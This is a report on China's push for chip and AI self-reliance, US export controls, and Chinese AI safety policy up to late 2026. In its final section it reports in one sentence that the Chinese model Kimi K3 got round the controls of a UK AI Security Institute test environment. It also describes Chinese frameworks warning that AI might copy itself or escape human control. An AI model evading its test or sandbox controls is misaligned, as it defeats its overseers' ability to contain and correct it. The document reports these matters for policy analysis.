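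Huawei could still design its own chips and have them made in Taiwan. The department blocked this in May and August 2020 by extending its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools or software. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. It had been making the Ascend 910, the AI processor that Huawei had launched a year earlier as an alternative to American ones.

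On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department moved from restricting individual companies to restricting a whole class of technology. It required a licence to sell China chips above set levels of computing power and data-transfer speed. The limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the standard processors for training large AI models. The rules also covered tools for making advanced chips, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips. The department cited China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had said that in such technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

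China answered with money, tax relief and new ways to raise capital:

- The state's main chip investment fund, which had raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round from 2014, raised about 204 billion yuan (some $29 billion) in a second round in October 2019.
- The Shanghai stock exchange opened a market for technology companies, the STAR Market, in July 2019.
- In August 2020 the State Council exempted makers of relatively advanced chips from corporate income tax for up to ten years.
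- The five-year plan of March 2021 put AI first among frontier technologies and called for research spending to grow by more than 7 percent a year.

National spending on research and development rose from about 1.97 trillion yuan in 2018 to 3.08 trillion in 2022. Basic research, a weakness that Xi and Tan had both stressed, rose only from 5.5 to 6.6 percent of the total.

Dependence on foreign chips did not fall quickly. China imported chips worth about $312 billion in 2018 and $416 billion in 2022, although many of them left the country again inside phones and computers. Some of the state's investment in chips was also badly spent. Tsinghua Unigroup, the state-backed group behind the memory-chip base that Xi had toured in Wuhan, defaulted on its bonds in November 2020. In July 2022 the Party's anti-corruption body announced that it was investigating the chip fund's chief executive.

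### Did American pressure create the drive for self-reliance?

Some people blame the United States for pushing China into self-reliance, and Xi has encouraged this view. In September 2018 he said that rising "unilateralism and protectionism" was forcing China to rely more on itself, and that this was "not a bad thing" (Sinocism, *It sure feels like things may be starting to spiral*, 2018). Others think China's drive for self-reliance came first and provoked the American measures.

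The dates strongly support the second view on the question of origin. A State Council plan of 2006 had already made indigenous innovation a national goal, and aimed to cut dependence on foreign technology to 30 percent or less by 2020. In September 2013 Xi complained of a "vicious circle" in which China imported technology, fell behind and imported again. Twice that year he used the expression 卡脖子 for the places where others have China by the throat. Many foreign readers associate it with the later American controls. When he said in May 2018 that core technology cannot be had by asking, buying or begging, he was only extending his 2013 statement that money cannot buy it. The chip fund also began four years before the ZTE ban.

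But foreign pressure on China also predated 2013, as Xi's complaints about foreign sellers that March show, so each side could truthfully say that it was reacting to the other. The United States and its allies had limited exports of sensitive technology to China since the Cold War, and in 2015 Washington stopped Intel from supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers.

China's drive for self-reliance provoked some of the US measures, but it is doubtful that it provoked others. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative justified tariffs by citing Chinese industrial policy at length, including Made in China 2025, a plan to replace foreign suppliers in advanced manufacturing. The US gave other grounds for its export controls, including sanctions violations, human rights in Xinjiang and military use. Sullivan's remark suggests that these may not have been the only motives. But he was defending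 an American lead, which China's progress would have threatened whether or not Beijing had a policy of self-reliance.

A week after the April speech, Axios' *China sounds alarm on tech self-reliance* (2018) reported that the self-reliance programmes were decades old but that the focus on them was "rapidly intensifying" under American pressure. Growth in total research spending barely changed, from about 11 percent a year between 2014 and 2018 to about 12 percent a year over the next four years. The effect on companies was much greater. Before 2019 a Chinese firm could usually buy the best chip from an American supplier, and Xi's appeals gave it little reason to choose a worse one. The Entity List gave firms a reason to switch, because a foreign supplier might now have to stop deliveries at any time.

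## Self-reliance and AI safety in Chinese policy, 2023 to December 2026

The Party held its next national conference on cybersecurity and informatization on 14 and 15 July 2023, five years after the one Xi addressed. This time Xi sent an instruction, which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang conveyed to the participants, according to China Daily's *Xi stresses advancing high-quality development of internet and information technology sector* (2023). Xi wanted a "solid" security barrier around China's internet and insisted that the Party manage the internet, as Reuters reported in *Xi Jinping calls for 'solid' security barrier around China's internet* (2023).

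None of the instruction's ten principles is about core technologies, which had their own passage in the 2018 speech. This is probably because the subject had moved to the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in March 2023. The cybersecurity conference was left with public opinion, security and regulation.

### Company duties for AI

On 13 July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies published China's first binding rules for generative AI, which produces text or images. The rules go further than the duties Xi gave internet companies in 2018 by making the company behind a chatbot responsible as the producer of what it writes. Companies must keep output in line with "core socialist values". If their service could sway public opinion, they must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. By the end of 2024, companies had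 registered 302 generative AI services.

The regulators relaxed some requirements after their April 2023 draft. The draft required output to be true and accurate, which no company could guarantee, while the final version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy. They also exempted research and any product not offered to the public in China. So the rules mainly control what Chinese users can read and leave developers fairly free to do research. One article of the rules encourages indigenous innovation in AI algorithms, frameworks and chips.

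The Cyberspace Administration also wanted companies to share more of their data on threats and incidents. Its 2023 guide to Xi's thinking on the cyber superpower goal, *General Secretary Xi Jinping's Introduction to Important Ideology*, argues in a chapter on security that the government cannot secure China's networks otherwise.

Xi led another Politburo study session on control of the internet in November 2025. CSET concluded, in the introduction to its translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session*, that he saw AI more as a help than a danger to the Party's control of online debate.

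### What Xi asked for in 2025

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Xi's orders on core technologies in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) are much more specific than those in its April 2018 summary. He said China had to "face disparities head-on", and told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and foundational software and to build AI hardware and software that work together under Chinese control.

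He also named policy tools, including tax, intellectual property and government procurement. Procurement may matter most, because a government that buys domestic products early gives them users their quality would not attract.

Xi gave applications about as much attention as self-reliance. He added China's complete range of industries to the advantages he had named in 2018, and he wanted companies to lead research with universities and users. He said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He had asked for most of this in 2018, but emergency response was new, and including it implies that some failures will get past the other measures.

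Sinocism called the session more bad news for Nvidia in China, and this proved right. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet American export rules. That autumn the regulator reportedly told large Chinese companies to stop buying another Nvidia model, which Washington also allowed them to buy.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues both lines of policy. In October 2025 the Party's recommendations for the plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in six fields. Four of these (chips, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials) closely match bottlenecks that Xi listed in May 2018. The plan also includes a promise to deepen "AI Plus", the programme for spreading AI through the economy and government. Yang Jianlei (2026) quotes this passage in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*,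 an article in a journal from the publisher of *Qiushi*.

In August 2025 the State Council set AI Plus targets of 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). It set no comparable target for the share of AI work that runs on Chinese chips.

### How self-reliant is Chinese AI?

Yang wrote in a Party journal in June 2026 that China had "not yet fundamentally" escaped foreign control over high-end chips for training AI. Xi had used almost the same words about key technologies in general eight years earlier. Yang added that the main software frameworks for building AI were still foreign and that Chinese researchers were better at improving existing methods than at inventing new ones. A Party journal has little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses, so the admission is more credible than most official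 claims of progress.

Market share is a worse measure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He was lobbying for permission to sell there. A share of new sales also leaves out chips that Chinese companies already own, rent in foreign data centres or obtain through smugglers. The share reflects what these companies can buy, which may be quite different from what they would choose.

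American policy has also changed direction repeatedly. Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023. In December 2025 President Trump said he would license sales to China of the H200, a much better processor than the H20. Jake Sullivan, who had left office by then, called this "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the decision, arguing that strict controls would needlessly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. That defence depends on the paper's claim that AI progress had levelled off, a claim that has since come to look wrong. According to a commentary from Fudan University, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said in May 2026 that it would be "dumb" to sell China technology it could copy and use to leap ahead. In November, Washington tightened the limits again just before Trump met Xi,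 according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The repeated changes give a Chinese company planning a data centre a reason to buy Chinese chips even when a better American chip is legally on sale.

China's chip imports fell from $416 billion in 2022 to about $349 billion in 2023, then recovered to about $386 billion in 2024. Much of the fall came from a worldwide slump in demand and memory prices. These totals cover every kind of chip, so they show that China's electronics industry as a whole still depends on foreign suppliers, but very little about AI.

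Chinese AI models have come much closer to American ones. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, gives results for three models that Chinese companies released with open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

| Model | Company | Result cited by Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Fourth of 189 models in an overall ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 |
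| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Close to the best closed models on a test of software repair |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | First on a test of finding software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 |

Zhou chose tests on which Chinese models did well, and American companies have released stronger models since. In the overall ranking, which is the fairest of the three results, the best Chinese model is near the front but behind the leaders. Such rankings measure ability, and a model trained on imported processors can score well, so the rankings cannot show that China has the independence Xi asked for.

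Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argued in DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the popularity of free Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Xi had warned Chinese companies against this kind of dependence in 2016.

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies often do this with their own models and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid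 customers to use it to build competing models. China called the accusations groundless.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, since the official's account supports tighter restrictions and people close to the developers would naturally give more credit to Chinese engineers. Anthropic, which has argued for strict chip controls, gave an account closer to the second in May, when it said that distillation, loopholes in those controls and access to computers abroad could together bring Chinese labs within a few months of American ones.

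If the American official is right, Chinese developers need continued access to each new American model to keep up, so China's progress in models is much weaker evidence of self-reliance than the rankings suggest. Even on the milder account, they depend partly on their American rivals. But if distillation were blocked, they would still have the models and skills they already have.

### "Always under human control"

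AI safety has been part of Xi's foreign policy since 18 October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. The initiative, Beijing's main statement on AI safety, calls for AI to remain under human control and for developers to make systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It also says every country has an equal right to develop AI. It opposes the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains, a complaint about export controls. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before.

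At home, regulators began to describe a more extreme danger, that AI could escape human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this to a safety framework issued under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance in September 2024. The framework says that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition names a sudden leap in intelligence as the trigger. Both editions are guidance and carry no penalties. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines on AI agents, which say developers should be able to detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour and list "operational loss of control" among the risks.

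Xi addressed AI safety in 2026, first at a Politburo study session on future technologies in January and then more directly at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he said countries must keep AI "always under human control" and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He distinguished AI's "inherent" risks from its "secondary" ones, roughly faults in the technology and effects of its use. In the same paragraph he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", his usual objection to American restrictions.

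Xi also said China's core "smart economy" industries were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. The State Council's 2017 plan set the same figure as the 2030 target for the core AI industry, but the new category may be broader.

China has been slow to pass the AI laws it promised. The State Council put a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and dropped it in 2025. On 3 November 2026 the national planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The earlier delay is a reason to be cautious about this promise.

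Two weeks later *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), in which an author signing as Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article warned that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The same post notes that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, and that the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

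The warning is one sentence in a long essay, and Qing spends more space on deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, the gap between rich and poor countries, and American export controls. Qing's proposals are also mild compared with the dangers the essay describes. Qing never proposes slowing development, and wants countries to start with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing lists military AI and joint risk assessment, which matter far more to human survival, among the areas where distrust between the great powers blocks progress.

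### What Trump and Xi agreed

US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded the agreement in their written accounts.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Xi then visited Washington and met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The evidence for what they agreed on AI varies considerably in quality.

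| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Written statements by both governments, September |
| A channel for communicating about AI incidents | Written statements by both governments, September |
| Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| "Joint guardrails" for AI | Trump's remarks to reporters, 20 November |
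| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks to CNBC, 20 November |

The September statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither statement says what counts as an incident or who would answer the call.

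Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would be the most important result of the talks if it held. But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released afterward, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The reported agreement is broader than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons but much less firmly established. It might also change little in practice, because a commander who approves a list of targets chosen by a computer is "involved" in the decision.

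The two leaders also seem to have wanted different things. Xi asked for human control of AI, while Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Do China's leaders take extreme risks seriously?

Americans who oppose slowing AI development often argue that the United States cannot slow down unless China does, and that China won't. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) asked a dozen specialists about this argument because so many people who rely on it admit to knowing little about China.

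Chinese leaders appear to have become more worried about AI safety. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, in the DigiChina forum, observed that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' speeches or get only a dutiful mention. In July 2026, Xi raised it prominently in Shanghai and, days earlier, at a national science conference. Lu thinks the danger seemed remote while Chinese models lagged. Those models are now good enough to cause trouble themselves. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got round the controls of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

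Other evidence suggests that officials worry more about people using AI against the state. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September 2026 on six risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. Chen worried most that deepfakes and influence campaigns could damage social stability, and then about cyberattacks. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that the essay does not mention human extinction. The *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, dismissed Anthropic's call to slow AI development as a Cold War tactic.

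Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, also in the forum, pointed out that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thought the phrase "loss of control" was new and probably referred to AI systems going wrong, but doubted that Xi meant what Western researchers mean by it.

Emphasizing AI safety also helps Beijing abroad, because it needs to sound responsible if it wants to write rules for other countries. The day before Xi's Shanghai speech, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and 10 African states, signed up to a China-led World AI Cooperation Organization, according to DW.

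These motives do not rule out real concern. The 2024 framework described AI competing with humans for control almost two years before Xi used such language in public, and its readers were mainly Chinese developers, so diplomacy does not explain it well. Chinese leaders probably believe that advanced AI could escape control, but they have not shown that they would give up much to prevent it. They have rejected calls to slow down, and Lu described their requirements for the underlying models as modest. The standards promised in November 2026 would be stronger evidence if they stopped a Chinese company from releasing a model it wanted to sell.
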